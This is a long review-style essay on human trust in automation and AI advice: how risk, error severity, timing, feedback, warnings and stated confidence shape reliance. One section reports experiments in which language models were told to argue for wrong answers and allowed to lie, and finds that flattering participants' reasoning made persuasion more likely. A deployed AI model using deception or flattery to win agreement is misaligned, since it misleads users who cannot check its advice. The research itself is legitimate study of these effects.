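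Hoesterey and Onnasch offer a simpler explanation. The human adviser gave no reasons and, in the high-risk scenario, always contradicted the map's record of past attacks, so participants had reason to hesitate before sending a convoy down a road with a history of bombs. Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn (2016), in *In Automation We Trust?*, also doubted that the human adviser's recommendations had been consistent across the scenarios.

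Pearson and colleagues gave a version of the convoy task to 126 students. Those who thought the situation was riskier trusted the human more, with a standardised regression coefficient of 0.23, while perceived risk had no clear relationship with trust in the map. But the researchers only measured how risky the task seemed and did not vary the risk. Some students may have thought the map's route was dangerous because they believed the human adviser.

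Sato and colleagues (2020) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft with a warning system that was right 70% of the time, and varied the risk by telling half of them that poor performance would mean repeating the experiment. The threat raised perceived risk from about 30 to 44 on a scale that ended at 60, but made no clear difference to overall trust or to where people looked. When the workload was high, however, people under threat trusted the system slightly more than the others did. Satterfield's two-experiment dissertation, *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation*, also reports mixed results for risk, though trust fell among people who saw the automation fail during training.

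Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what participants could do about the risk. A driver who is worried about the automation can take the wheel, but participants in the convoy task mostly chose between two advisers, so a worried participant could only look for the one with better evidence. Experiments like these can find opposite effects on reliance even if people in all of them respond sensibly to risk.

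### Grave and trivial decisions

People don't always respond sensibly, though. For *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) asked 143 students in Germany in November 2020 to imagine running a service business. They could assign the work to an algorithm, which succeeded 70% of the time, or to human experts, who succeeded 60% of the time. Each student saw one of six services and earned €4 if the work succeeded. A draw from a pack of ten cards decided whether it did, with seven winning cards for the algorithm and six for the experts, so students who chose the experts gave up €0.40 on average.

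| Service | Average gravity (0 to 10) | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Reading MRI scans | 9.42 | 54% |
| Driving passengers | 8.88 | 52% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.68 | 45% |
| Choosing recipes | 7.87 | 61% |
| Matching people for dates | 6.33 | 75% |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.52 | 76% |

In the study by Filiz and colleagues, 50.7% of participants chose the algorithm for the three gravest services and 70.8% chose it for the other three. Each extra point of perceived gravity was associated with a 3.9 percentage point lower chance of choosing the algorithm (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 7.3). Filiz and colleagues call this "the tragedy of algorithm aversion", because people reject the better option most often when success is most important. They had expected people to think harder about grave decisions and so choose the algorithm more often.

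The checking rule can't explain this result, because the students couldn't check anything. They chose between two success rates, and the algorithm's was higher in every scenario. If they cared about the imaginary patients, higher stakes should have made the algorithm more attractive. Perhaps they thought a machine shouldn't decide a criminal case, or felt they would bear more of the blame if a machine failed. In either case, risk would be changing which adviser people find acceptable rather than making them more careful.

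The services also differ in ways other than gravity. Filiz and colleagues compared all ten ways of dividing the six into two groups of three, and only the division by gravity gave a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.014), although another came close (*p* = 0.056). Recipes received a surprisingly high gravity rating, so not every service in the "trivial" group was rated as trivial. The students had the same amount of their own money at stake for every service. Two earlier studies, which used written scenarios and did not pay people for good decisions, had conflicting results. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found that distrust of algorithms varied with the task, while Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova found that the seriousness of the consequences made no difference.

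### Experiments with money at stake

In two recent papers, participants' own money depended on their answers. In Johnson (2025), *Raising the Stakes*, 52 people diagnosed an invented bone disease from pictures of creatures made of blocks. They judged 40 pictures alone, then again with suggestions from an AI that was right about 28. In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and participants could lose a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75%. In the high-stakes group, it was life-threatening and they could lose £4.50 if their accuracy fell below 90%.

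People in the high-stakes group took longer over each decision with the AI (*d* = 0.44) but were no more accurate. They followed more of the AI's wrong suggestions, although Johnson had predicted they would follow fewer. When participants first answered correctly and the AI then suggested the wrong answer, the typical person kept the right answer 42% of the time at low stakes and 33% at high stakes, a difference just short of statistical significance. The median trust rating was 3.38 in both groups.

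In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep a correct answer against the AI's advice, but Johnson's estimates imply that this relationship almost disappeared in the high-stakes group. Johnson suggests that participants found their own judgements hard to verify and, under pressure, deferred to the AI or let it share the responsibility.

The study's design, as well as its small sample, is a reason to be cautious about these results. Both groups gave the importance of the diagnosis a median rating of 5 out of 5, so the higher bonus and the more frightening disease may have done little to make the task feel more serious. The bonus also depended on accuracy over the whole session, so it was not obvious how much money a single mistake would lose.

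Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) attached the stakes to each question in their experiments for *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In three of the five experiments, with about 2,500 participants between them, some people gained ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one. With those payments, answering makes sense only for someone who is more than 50% sure.

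In the first of these three experiments, people asked the AI for advice on an average of 5.44 of the six questions when nothing was at stake and 4.93 when money was at stake. In the second, where a reminder of the payments appeared before every question, the average fell from 5.27 to 4.53 with money at stake. Among people with access to the AI, the stakes raised the share of correct answers from 10% to 17% in one experiment and from 11% to 16% in the other. In the third experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and the share rose from 7% to 14%. The AI's advice was no better when money was at stake, so Marcoccia and colleagues think people followed it less.

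Putting money at stake affected how often people admitted ignorance far less than having an AI answer available did. In the experiment with reminders, people with the AI declined to answer 8% of the time when money was at stake and 2% of the time when nothing was. Without the AI, the figures were 41% and 32%. The stake was only ten cents, however, so these results are weak evidence of what a doctor or a pilot would do.

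Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments were much larger than Johnson's and gave similar results each time, so they are better evidence that people rely on advice somewhat less when they have something to lose. The tasks may also explain part of the difference. In the film quiz, people did better from memory than with the AI, so almost any move away from its advice helped. Johnson's participants had an AI that was right 70% of the time, and they could check it only by looking again at a picture they had already found confusing. For them the *d* in the checking rule was low, and a larger bonus did not raise it.

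## The view that the severity of an error matters most

If people judge AI advice mainly by the severity of its errors, one grave mistake can outweigh years of good advice, and a system's accuracy will be a poor guide to how much they trust it. Parents judge babysitters in this way. They won't rehire one who left a toddler alone beside a swimming pool, even if the previous fifty evenings, 98% of the total, went perfectly.

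People have good reason to care how bad a system's errors are, since under the checking rule how bad an error would be counts as much as how likely it is. But this argument is about errors in general, so someone who thinks severity matters most also has to show that people lose more trust after a serious error than after a trivial one when the system is right equally often.

### One mistake in fourteen images

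In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) kept the number of errors the same and varied their severity. They recruited 364 people online in September 2024. Some played military operators on a battlefield, and the others played social media moderators who protect teenagers from harmful content. Everyone saw 14 images that an AI had labelled, said whether they agreed with each label, and then learned the correct one.

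The AI made no mistakes for about a quarter of the participants. For the rest it made one, a false alarm in which it labelled something harmless as dangerous. The false alarm was either mild or severe, as rated by 117 other people, and it came first, last or somewhere in between. After the last image, participants answered 12 questions about their trust in the AI, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Position of the error | Average trust, severe-error groups | Average trust, mild-error groups |
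|---|---|---|
| First | 2.98 | 3.24 |
| Random | 3.05 | 3.27 |
| Last | 2.72 | 3.30 |
| No error | 3.40 | 3.26 |

Overall, trust averaged 3.03 in the severe-error groups and 3.27 in the mild-error groups. Excluding the people in the bottom row, who saw no error, the averages are about 2.92 and 3.27. A mild error made almost no difference to trust wherever it came, while a severe one lowered it, especially when it came last. The AI was correct on 13 of the 14 images whether the error was mild or severe, so its accuracy can't explain the difference.

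It is harder to say how large the effect of severity was, because the published statistics disagree. Freel and colleagues give a partial eta squared of 0.04, which is between small and medium. They also give the test statistic from which anyone can calculate that figure, *F*(1, 348) = 4.28, and it leads to a much smaller one:

4.28 / (4.28 + 348) = 0.012

That would make the effect of severity small. However, the group averages fit the printed partial eta squared of 0.04 better, because a gap of 0.24 points with a standard deviation of about 0.6 is a *d* of 0.4, which corresponds to about that value. The most likely explanation is that the *F* statistic compares severe and mild errors in only one combination of setting and timing, as some statistical software does by default. The baseline's sum of squares in the same analysis is consistent with this. It is 194.6, about what a single group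 of 22 people would produce, whereas all 364 participants would produce about 3,600.

If so, 0.012 understates the average effect. Among people who saw an error, severity lowered trust by about 0.35 points (*d* of about 0.55). When the error came last, severity lowered trust by 0.58 points (*d* of about 0.95). The first effect is less than half the one Gegoff and colleagues found between software with 65% and 90% reliability, although that was a very large difference in reliability.

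Freel and colleagues attribute the effect of timing to recency bias, the tendency to give recent events too much weight. People who saw a severe error first also saw 13 correct answers afterwards, which gave them a chance to regain some trust. The researchers warn that a company could exploit this by ending sessions with correct answers, but did not test whether that would work.

The setting had no significant effect on average trust. When Freel and colleagues compared individual groups, every significant difference involved the military operators who saw a severe error last. Their trust was 0.74 to 0.91 points lower than in the groups from which they differed significantly. The evidence is weak for the researchers' conclusion that high stakes make a severe error more damaging. Trust among the social media moderators was also lower after a severe final error than after no error, by 0.55 points,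 though this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A direct test of whether the setting changed the combined effect of severity and timing was also not significant (*p* = 0.58).

Participants' comments suggest that many of them weighed the one error against the rest of the AI's record. One wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Another said that the mistake could have cost lives and that a human would not have made it. The second point is a complaint about competence. An AI that mistakes something obviously harmless for a weapon looks both dangerous and stupid, and either impression could lower trust.

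### How much one error should count

A standard calculation in statistics shows how far one error should change a person's estimate of a system's reliability. Suppose a doctor has used a program for 20 cases, and it was right in 18 of them. A Beta distribution can represent what the doctor believes about the program's true hit rate. Statisticians write it as Beta(18, 2), where the first number counts the right answers and the second counts the wrong ones. The expected reliability is

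18 / (18 + 2) = 0.90

If the next answer is wrong, the belief becomes Beta(18, 3), and the expected reliability falls to 18/21, or 0.857. Nine correct answers in a row would bring it back to 0.90.

This calculation does not include harm, so expected reliability falls to 0.857 whether the error delayed a letter or killed a patient. A longer record also reduces the effect of each error. After 180 right answers and 20 wrong ones, another error lowers expected reliability only from 0.90 to 0.896. On this reasoning, a single mistake should almost never outweigh years of good advice.

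Severity deserves extra weight if it changes how much harm the doctor expects future errors to cause. Suppose the first two errors each caused 10 units of harm, so the doctor expects 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit per case. If the third error also causes 10 units, the expected harm rises to 0.143 × 10, or about 1.4 units per case. If it causes 1,000 units, the average harm of the three errors is 340, and the expected harm rises to almost 49 units per case. The estimate of reliability is 0.857 either way, but the more severe error gives the doctor a much stronger reason to stop using the program. A doctor who already knew that an error could cause 1,000 units of harm would learn much less from seeing one happen.

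A grave error may also reveal a kind of failure that the user thought impossible. Suppose the doctor is 99% sure that the program is basically sound and sees a 1% chance of a deep flaw. A sound program makes a certain gross error once in 100,000 cases, and a flawed one makes it once in 100. After seeing that error once, the doctor should think it about 91% likely that the program is flawed. A small slip that both kinds of program make equally often would leave that probability at 1%.

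In this second example, the error reduces trust because it is surprising, and the harm is incidental. For the same reason, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) predicted that errors on easy tasks would reduce reliance more than errors on hard ones. Severe errors are often surprising too, because designers and regulators try hardest to prevent them. An experiment that compares severe errors with trivial ones will therefore usually vary surprise as well.

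The participants in Freel and colleagues' experiment did not follow the Beta calculation closely. The calculation gives the same result for 13 correct labels and one wrong one in any order, unless the user thinks the system is getting worse. Under it, a mild error should also lower trust a little, but the participants' trust barely changed after one. They seem to have reacted only to errors that mattered.

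### Robots with small and large faults

Some errors by household robots are both harmful and very surprising. For *The impact of peoples' personal dispositions and personalities on their trust*, Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2018) first asked 50 people to rate 20 possible robot errors from 1 (small) to 7 (big). Putting the owner's phone in the toaster to charge it scored 6.18, and telling a visitor the owner's secrets scored 6.12. Leaving a drink on the wrong side of the table scored 2.56.

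The researchers then showed other participants an online story about a robot called Jace and analysed the answers of the 154 who had paid attention. Jace did ten household tasks. In one version it did them all correctly. In the other four it got the first three and the last three wrong, and these versions differed in whether the errors were all small, all big, small then big, or big then small. Finally, a fire broke out in the kitchen. Participants could leave it to Jace, fight it alone, fight it together with Jace, or get out and call the fire brigade.

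People's choices were moderately associated with which version they had seen (Cramér's *V* = 0.26, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Those who had seen only big errors were more likely than the others to fight the fire alone. But the 0.26 also covers the people who had seen no errors, and they differed from the average even more, in the direction of trusting Jace. So the association partly reflects whether Jace made errors, and only partly how bad they were.

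In *A matter of consequences* (2023), Rossi and colleagues returned to these data and broke down the choices. Puzzlingly, people who had seen six big errors left the fire to Jace about as often as chance would predict, but they were less willing to fight it together with Jace and more likely to fight it alone. The paper also concludes that severe errors damage trust most when they come early, whereas Freel and colleagues found the most damage at the end. The two teams may not really disagree, because the earlier analysis of the same 154 people found no significant effect of timing.

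Jace also got six tasks out of ten wrong in every version with errors. An owner would have good reason to doubt such a robot even if its errors were small. Participants also never had to weigh one severe error against a long record of success.

In another experiment, severity seemed to matter less. In *Take One For the Team* (van Waveren, Carter and Leite, 2019), participants solved an escape room with a humanoid robot that a person controlled remotely. At the end of the game, the robot either worked correctly or made an error with a low or high impact. People's ratings of its warmth and competence, and of how uncomfortable it made them, did not differ between the three groups. Those who saw the low-impact failure were less confident that the robot would be reliable in future games. Van Waveren and colleagues suggest that people may blame themselves or the team more when a failure is costly.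 If that is right, severe errors may damage trust most when the user is only watching, as Freel and colleagues' participants mostly were, and less when the user shares the work.

### People on the tracks

Research on driverless trains provides the strongest evidence that people judge a system by the harm its errors could do. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) ran three experiments with 33 people each. Participants saw 48 sequences of ten images, in which people stood, walked or lay near railway tracks. Red highlights, which Müller had placed by hand, marked the people an AI had supposedly detected. Participants rated how well the AI had done, from 0 to 100.

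An instruction video explained that the AI could not judge danger and that its only task was to find people. By that standard, missing someone on the platform is as bad as missing someone on the rails, if both are equally easy to see, but participants did not apply that standard. In the first experiment, when the AI missed people who were relatively hard to see, the average rating was 81.9 if they were far away and out of the train's path, and 36.3 if they were close and in the train's path. No other factor that Müller examined made as much difference.

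Distance complicates this comparison, because people close to the camera look bigger and missing them may seem less excusable. But the effect remains among people less than 40 metres from the train. The average rating was 68.6 when they were beside the train's path and 36.3 when they were in it. The gap was also about 30 points in the other two experiments.

The number of errors had less influence. Participants gave somewhat higher ratings when the AI missed a person in only two of the ten images, but ratings did not clearly differ between missing the person in three images and missing them in all ten. Missing someone in plain view lowered the average rating by about 12 points compared with missing someone who was harder to see.

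The participants rated the AI's performance, and someone could give an AI a low rating and still rely on it. They also judged many sequences one after another, which makes differences between the sequences easy to notice. Even so, the results are hard to explain if people mainly count right and wrong answers, because the participants had been told what the AI's task was and lowered their ratings for something outside that task.

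### False alarms and misses

A detection system can miss something that is there or raise a false alarm about something that isn't. Many older experiments found that false alarms damage trust and performance more than misses do. Müller points out that most of these experiments used difficult detection tasks. In such tasks, the operator hears every false alarm but may not notice a miss. When Madhavan and colleagues made both kinds of error easy to spot in a 2006 experiment, the effects on trust were similar.

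Müller's participants could see both false alarms and misses, and in the second experiment they judged misses more harshly. A miss could kill someone, while a false alarm might make a train brake unnecessarily. The average rating was 95.1 for sequences without errors, 78.8 for those in which the AI highlighted an object such as a safety vest, and 65.3 for those in which it missed a person.

Most of the difference came from misses that put somebody in danger. Hardly any of the falsely highlighted objects were in the train's path, so Müller repeated the comparison using only people and objects outside it. Misses still had lower ratings at close range (68.5 versus 77.8 for false alarms), but at greater distances the ratings were almost the same. People apparently objected to the possible collision and had no general preference for one type of error. With a spam filter, they might well prefer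 misses, since a miss leaves an advertisement in the inbox and a false alarm can hide a job offer.

In the third experiment, sequences with both a miss and a false alarm had an average rating of 65.1, compared with 71.5 for those with only a miss. The false alarm therefore lowered the rating by about 6 points, whereas a false alarm by itself had lowered it by about 16 in the second experiment. The two figures come from different groups of people, but they suggest that a minor error matters less when there is also a serious one.

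Freel and colleagues included only false alarms in their experiment. They left out misses because people had reacted differently to the two kinds of error in earlier research and in their own pilot work. An AI that misses a real weapon might lose more trust than one that reports a weapon where there is none, so their results may understate the effect of the worst errors.

### Harm by choice

People also lose trust in a system that works as designed if they object to what it does. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) compared such choices with errors while keeping the harm the same. In a computer game, 44 students went on two scouting missions through areas with hidden explosives. Half followed a human soldier and half a four-legged robot, which was supposed to detect the explosives and lead them around the danger. On each mission, an explosion went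 off a few metres ahead and hurt nobody.

On one mission, the guide then explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. On the other, it explained that it had known the danger but had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Participants rated the guide's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5 before the explosion, after it, and after the explanation.

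| Average rating | Before explosion | After explosion | After explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability, choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence, error | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence, choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity, error | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity, choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The explosion lowered every rating, and it lowered ratings of ability the most. Ratings of benevolence and integrity recovered almost completely when participants learned that the explosion was due to an error. When they learned that it was due to a choice, integrity ratings stayed low and benevolence ratings fell further. Participants rated the human and the robot equally.

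The explosion was the same on both missions, but participants rated the guide's benevolence 1.1 points lower after it chose speed over safety than after it made an error. This is hard to explain if severity is measured only by harm. Reasonable expectations of future danger can't fully explain the difference either. A guide that trades safety for speed will probably do it again, but a guide with a weak sensor will also miss the next explosive. Participants seem to have objected to the guide's priorities as well as to the risk.

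The guide's wording may have contributed to the result. The guide that had made an error said "I failed to advise you correctly", which is close to an apology, while the guide that had made a choice defended it. Some participants also blamed the sensor and excused the guide, even when the guide was a robot and the sensor was part of it. Participants liked the guide less after a choice, but there was no significant difference in whether they would take it on another mission. Kox and colleagues had only 44 participants, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

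### Unfair recommendations

Unfair treatment is another violation that a hit rate may not reflect. In an online experiment published in 2022, 121 people in Germany, nearly all of them psychology students, imagined hiring trainees for an insurance company that wanted satisfied customers, innovation and diversity. In each of 12 rounds, they accepted or rejected a shortlist from either a human colleague or an automated system. In rounds five to eight, the shortlists consisted mostly of men, although about as many women as men had applied. Before round nine, participants received an apology and a message that the problem had been solved.

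| Shortlists accepted | Rounds 1–4 | Rounds 5–8 | Rounds 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the human colleague | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| From the automated system | 69% | 28% | 69% |

Acceptance fell by more than 40 percentage points when the shortlists were mostly male, although nobody had shown that the men were unsuitable for the job. But participants could see the company's diversity goal, so a mostly male shortlist also failed at the task. They could also reject a bad shortlist without losing trust in whoever produced it. Acceptance returned to exactly its earlier level as soon as the shortlists were balanced again, which suggests that people were mostly judging each shortlist on its merits.

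The ratings are better evidence about trust. Participants' trust fell after the unfair shortlists, and it fell further for the human colleague than for the automated system. They had rated the system's integrity higher from the start, and that rating fell less. The researchers suggest that people are slower to see an intention to discriminate in a machine. In the study by Kox and colleagues, by contrast, participants judged human and robot alike, but the robot had announced that its choice was deliberate. A shortlist includes no such announcement, so people have to decide for themselves whether the bias was intended. The sample is less representative than its size suggests, because the researchers excluded 90 of the original 211 participants, mostly for misremembering whether their adviser was human or whether they had heard that it could make errors.

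People don't always regard bias as a serious error. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), an experiment on chatbot apologies, participants reacted to a biased answer, an invented one and a factual mistake. Their ratings of how bad the errors were, and of whether they would keep using the chatbot, did not differ significantly between the three (*p* = 0.08). In 40% of the comments on the biased answer, people called it a minor error, while others saw it as a serious breach of trust. Designers can't judge how severe an error is from its type alone, because users disagree about how much the same error matters.

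## When users never learn whether the advice was right

A wrong answer can lower users' trust only if they learn that it was wrong. In most of the experiments where errors damaged trust, the researchers either told participants the right answer, as Gegoff, Freel and their colleagues did, or chose mistakes that were hard to miss. Outside the laboratory, users often have neither the right answer nor an obvious mistake to alert them. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to take a job, or how to settle a quarrel with a sister, may never find out whether the advice was good. In that case, how often the system is right and how severe its errors are can't affect their trust. The risk of the situation still can, because they know roughly what is at stake before they ask.

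### Five conversations with an AI assistant

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) describes four experiments on trust in AI advice with and without feedback. Participants first answered 30 questions, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. Most of the questions were about physics or probability. One asked which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forwards (the answer is forwards). Students in a preliminary test got only 47% of the questions right, slightly worse than guessing.

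Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in a chat window and answered them again. The adviser was a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. On the first four questions, a helpful adviser always argued for the right answer, a mixed one did so half the time, and an unhelpful one never did. Each agreed with the participant's original answer twice and disagreed twice. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed, and the main measure was how often participants switched to its answer.

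In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, 95% of those with the helpful adviser switched to its answer, compared with 80% for the mixed adviser and 61% for the unhelpful one. Students were therefore less likely to follow an adviser with a worse record, but most still followed one that had just been wrong four times in a row.

That may be more reasonable than it looks. The participant had been unsure about the fifth question, and someone who is guessing is better off following any adviser who is right more than half the time. Suppose a student started with the same belief about chatbots as the doctor in the earlier example, who had seen 18 right answers and two wrong ones. After four more errors, the student would still expect the chatbot to be right 75% of the time (18/24).

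The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students who never learned the right answers. The adviser's record made no difference. The helpful adviser persuaded 90% of participants on the fifth question, the mixed one 88%, and the unhelpful one 89%.

These two experiments took place at different times, so the third randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. It was also a harder test of the adviser's influence, because the fifth question was now the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Some participants had no conversation and saw only a one-message hint that named an answer without giving a reason.

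| Share who switched to the wrong answer | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the unhelpful adviser persuaded somewhat more people than the helpful one, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.35). The adviser's record therefore had no detectable effect, whereas its effect was very large when people received feedback.

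Feedback did not protect everyone from wrong advice. Of the people who had seen the helpful adviser get four answers right, two thirds then gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of. Their trust fitted the adviser's record, but it led them to make a mistake. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly start with high trust in AI and lose it when they see errors. The difference between 38% and 67% for the helpful adviser suggests that good feedback can also raise trust.

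People without feedback did resist some bad arguments. In the second experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them on one of the first four questions, they switched to its answer 83% of the time if it was the helpful adviser, which was right, and 53% of the time if it was the unhelpful one, which was wrong. But the weak arguments didn't make them trust the adviser less on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answers, but needed confirmation before concluding that the adviser was unreliable.

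Even with feedback, participants couldn't tell what kind of failure they had seen. In the first experiment, the unhelpful adviser was following instructions to argue for wrong answers, but participants thought this about as likely (5.9 out of 7) as honest errors (5.7). In the study by Kox and colleagues, people judged a guide more harshly for a harmful choice than for an error, but the guide had told them which it was. A user who learns only that the advice was wrong may badly misjudge how serious the failure was.

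### Hints, human advisers and flattery

In the third experiment, conversations were much more persuasive than hints, with 42% of participants switching after a conversation and 17% after a hint. But when participants received feedback, a good record made both more persuasive, and the main test found no clear difference in the size of that effect. People may have learned only that the source was usually right, as they might with a weather forecast, without the conversation building any special kind of trust.

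The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. It used OpenAI's newer GPT-5 and adults recruited online. The 263 who made decisions all received feedback. The human advisers were other participants, and the researchers assigned them an answer to defend in the same way. Across all five questions, people's final answers matched the AI's 83% of the time and the human's 65%. These figures include questions on which the person and the adviser agreed from the start.

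On the fifth question, the AI persuaded 90% of people when all its earlier answers had been right and 55% when half had been. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, and the difference was not significant. Perhaps people expect a machine to be more consistent than a person. A simpler explanation is that the human advisers often didn't understand the answers they were defending. When they argued for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI, and one of them claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. A correct answer may do little to build trust in an adviser whose reasons for it are wrong, and an expert would probably have done better.

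Users who get no feedback can't rely on the argument alone to expose bad advice, because an AI can often argue persuasively for a false answer. Jones and colleagues pooled the questions on which the adviser's record could not explain the result, and found that the AI persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood. This advantage for the truth grew with people's confidence in their original answer, from about one percentage point at 50% confidence to about 17 points at 90%. It came mainly from people who were confidently right and refused to change their answers. Most people consult an AI when they are unsure, so the advantage would give them little protection. Confidence was also a poor guide to who needed protection, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

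The researchers also used a language model to label the tactics in 3,563 conversations. Flattery had the most consistent association with success. When the AI's opening message complimented the participant's reasoning, the odds that it would win them over were about 2.5 times as high, even after allowing for how the participant had begun the conversation. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, and the AI may have complimented people who already seemed willing to agree. Flattery also can't be essential, because GPT-5 was also very persuasive but used it in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

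People who said they enjoy thinking hard about problems were somewhat harder to persuade. People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade than others, although they had answered more questions correctly at the start.

All the participants who received no feedback were students at one American university, so that result may not apply equally to other people. The conversations were also short, averaging just over a minute in the first experiment, and took place in one sitting. Someone who uses the same assistant for months has many more chances to notice its mistakes. Real assistants are rarely wrong every time, and they seldom argue for an answer they have the information to reject. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, and the researchers excluded anyone who admitted looking things up. The experiments therefore can't show whether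 people with more to lose would have checked the advice, as we would expect if risk matters most.

### Errors that users can spot for themselves

People without feedback can still compare advice with their own opinion. Suppose a user is right with probability *q* on questions with two possible answers, the AI is right with probability *r*, and their errors are independent. They will agree with probability

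*qr* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)

If the user is right 90% of the time, they will agree with a 90% reliable AI on 82% of questions and with an AI that is guessing on 50%. After a few dozen questions, the user could probably tell the two apart. But if the user is guessing, *q* is 0.5 and they will agree with the AI on half of the questions, however reliable it is. Jones and colleagues deliberately created this second situation. Their participants had been right about exactly two of the first four questions, and every adviser agreed with exactly two of their answers, so they could not have learned anything about the advisers by counting agreements.

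Most people are expert in some matters and ignorant in others. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, studied this mix of knowledge with 300 people and a simulated AI that named the shapes or animals in images. Half of the images were familiar, such as a circle or a cat. The others were obscure animals, such as the markhor, or shapes the researchers had made up and given names like "Pyrangle". The AI correctly named 80% of the first ten images, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten, and nobody told participants when it was wrong.

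Participants could tell whether the AI's answers were right more than 99% of the time for familiar shapes and 90% of the time for familiar animals. They did no better than chance on unfamiliar images, so they used the familiar ones as a guide. If the AI had just named a familiar image correctly, the odds that they would accept its next answer about an unfamiliar one were about 1.6 times as high. Someone who would otherwise accept half of those answers would then accept about 62%. When the AI's accuracy dropped, average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals.

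These people responded to correctness without feedback because they could spot errors themselves, such as a program calling an octopus a snake. Judging an AI by the answers they can check works well if it is about equally good at the tasks they can't check. But a language model that explains photosynthesis correctly may still invent the details of an obscure court case, and a user who has checked only the explanation of photosynthesis will then trust it too much.

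The 131 participants in *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) had a harder job because they only partly understood the task. They either sorted abstract shapes into two types by rules they had to work out, or judged whether pictures were real photographs or AI-generated. They did this once alone, and again in a later session with advice from a supposed AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first. Its accuracy then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in three blocks of 24 images, before returning to 90%.

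Participants' answers matched the advice on 86% of the images where it was right and 45% of those where it was wrong, so they evidently recognised many of the errors. But their trust ratings didn't shift clearly when the AI's accuracy dropped to 75%, only after the two blocks where accuracy was even lower.

The paper is inconsistent about whether trust rose or fell after the advice got worse. According to the abstract, it rose, and the signs of the printed regression coefficients fit that reading. The results section and the conclusion report a fall, as does Peters in a Paderborn University press release, *AI study shows*. A fall is more likely, since the researchers expected one and describe it at length. Once the advice improved, participants' use of it recovered, but their ratings did not.

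### Prior expectations and warnings

People who can't judge the advice have to rely at first on their expectations of the adviser. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation, before it had a track record. Human advisers persuaded 50%. The chat window called both "an advisor", but 94% of the people who had talked to the AI later identified it as an AI. They may have expected a machine to know the answer, or found its arguments better. A supplier's claim about accuracy can also raise expectations.

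Warnings are an obvious way to make users less trusting, and many chatbots carry one. Peters and Scharlau told some of their participants to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The warning did not improve their performance. They were perhaps a little better at resisting wrong advice, but they also benefited less from correct advice.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* had a more encouraging result. In one of its experiments, participants classified samples of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice about samples in which 60% of the cells were dark. People who worked without the AI misclassified only 4% of these samples. With the AI, people misclassified 35% if they had not been warned that it could err and 32% if they had. The warning made more difference in the second phase, when the error rates on such samples were 24% without it and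 15% with it. In both studies, people still followed a good deal of wrong advice after being told to expect some.

### Confidence and fluency

Users who can't judge whether an answer is right can still tell how certain the AI sounds. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI and rated their confidence in each decision. They were more confident when the advice was correct (partial eta squared = 0.03), but the AI's level of certainty had a larger effect (0.12). Both differences were small in absolute terms. For example, among people who saw no explanation, average confidence was 5.88 out of 7 when the AI was very certain and 5.68 when it was not. Confidence in one's own decision is also not quite the same as trust in the AI. And if the AI was more certain about easier questions, the ease of those questions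 may explain part of the effect.

An experiment can rule out that last explanation by changing only the wording. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes a design that randomly assigns pieces of AI reasoning either words like "perhaps" and "might" or words like "definitely" and "obvious", whether or not the reasoning is sound. It also cites earlier findings that a confident tone raises trust even in wrong answers, while a hedged tone lowers it.

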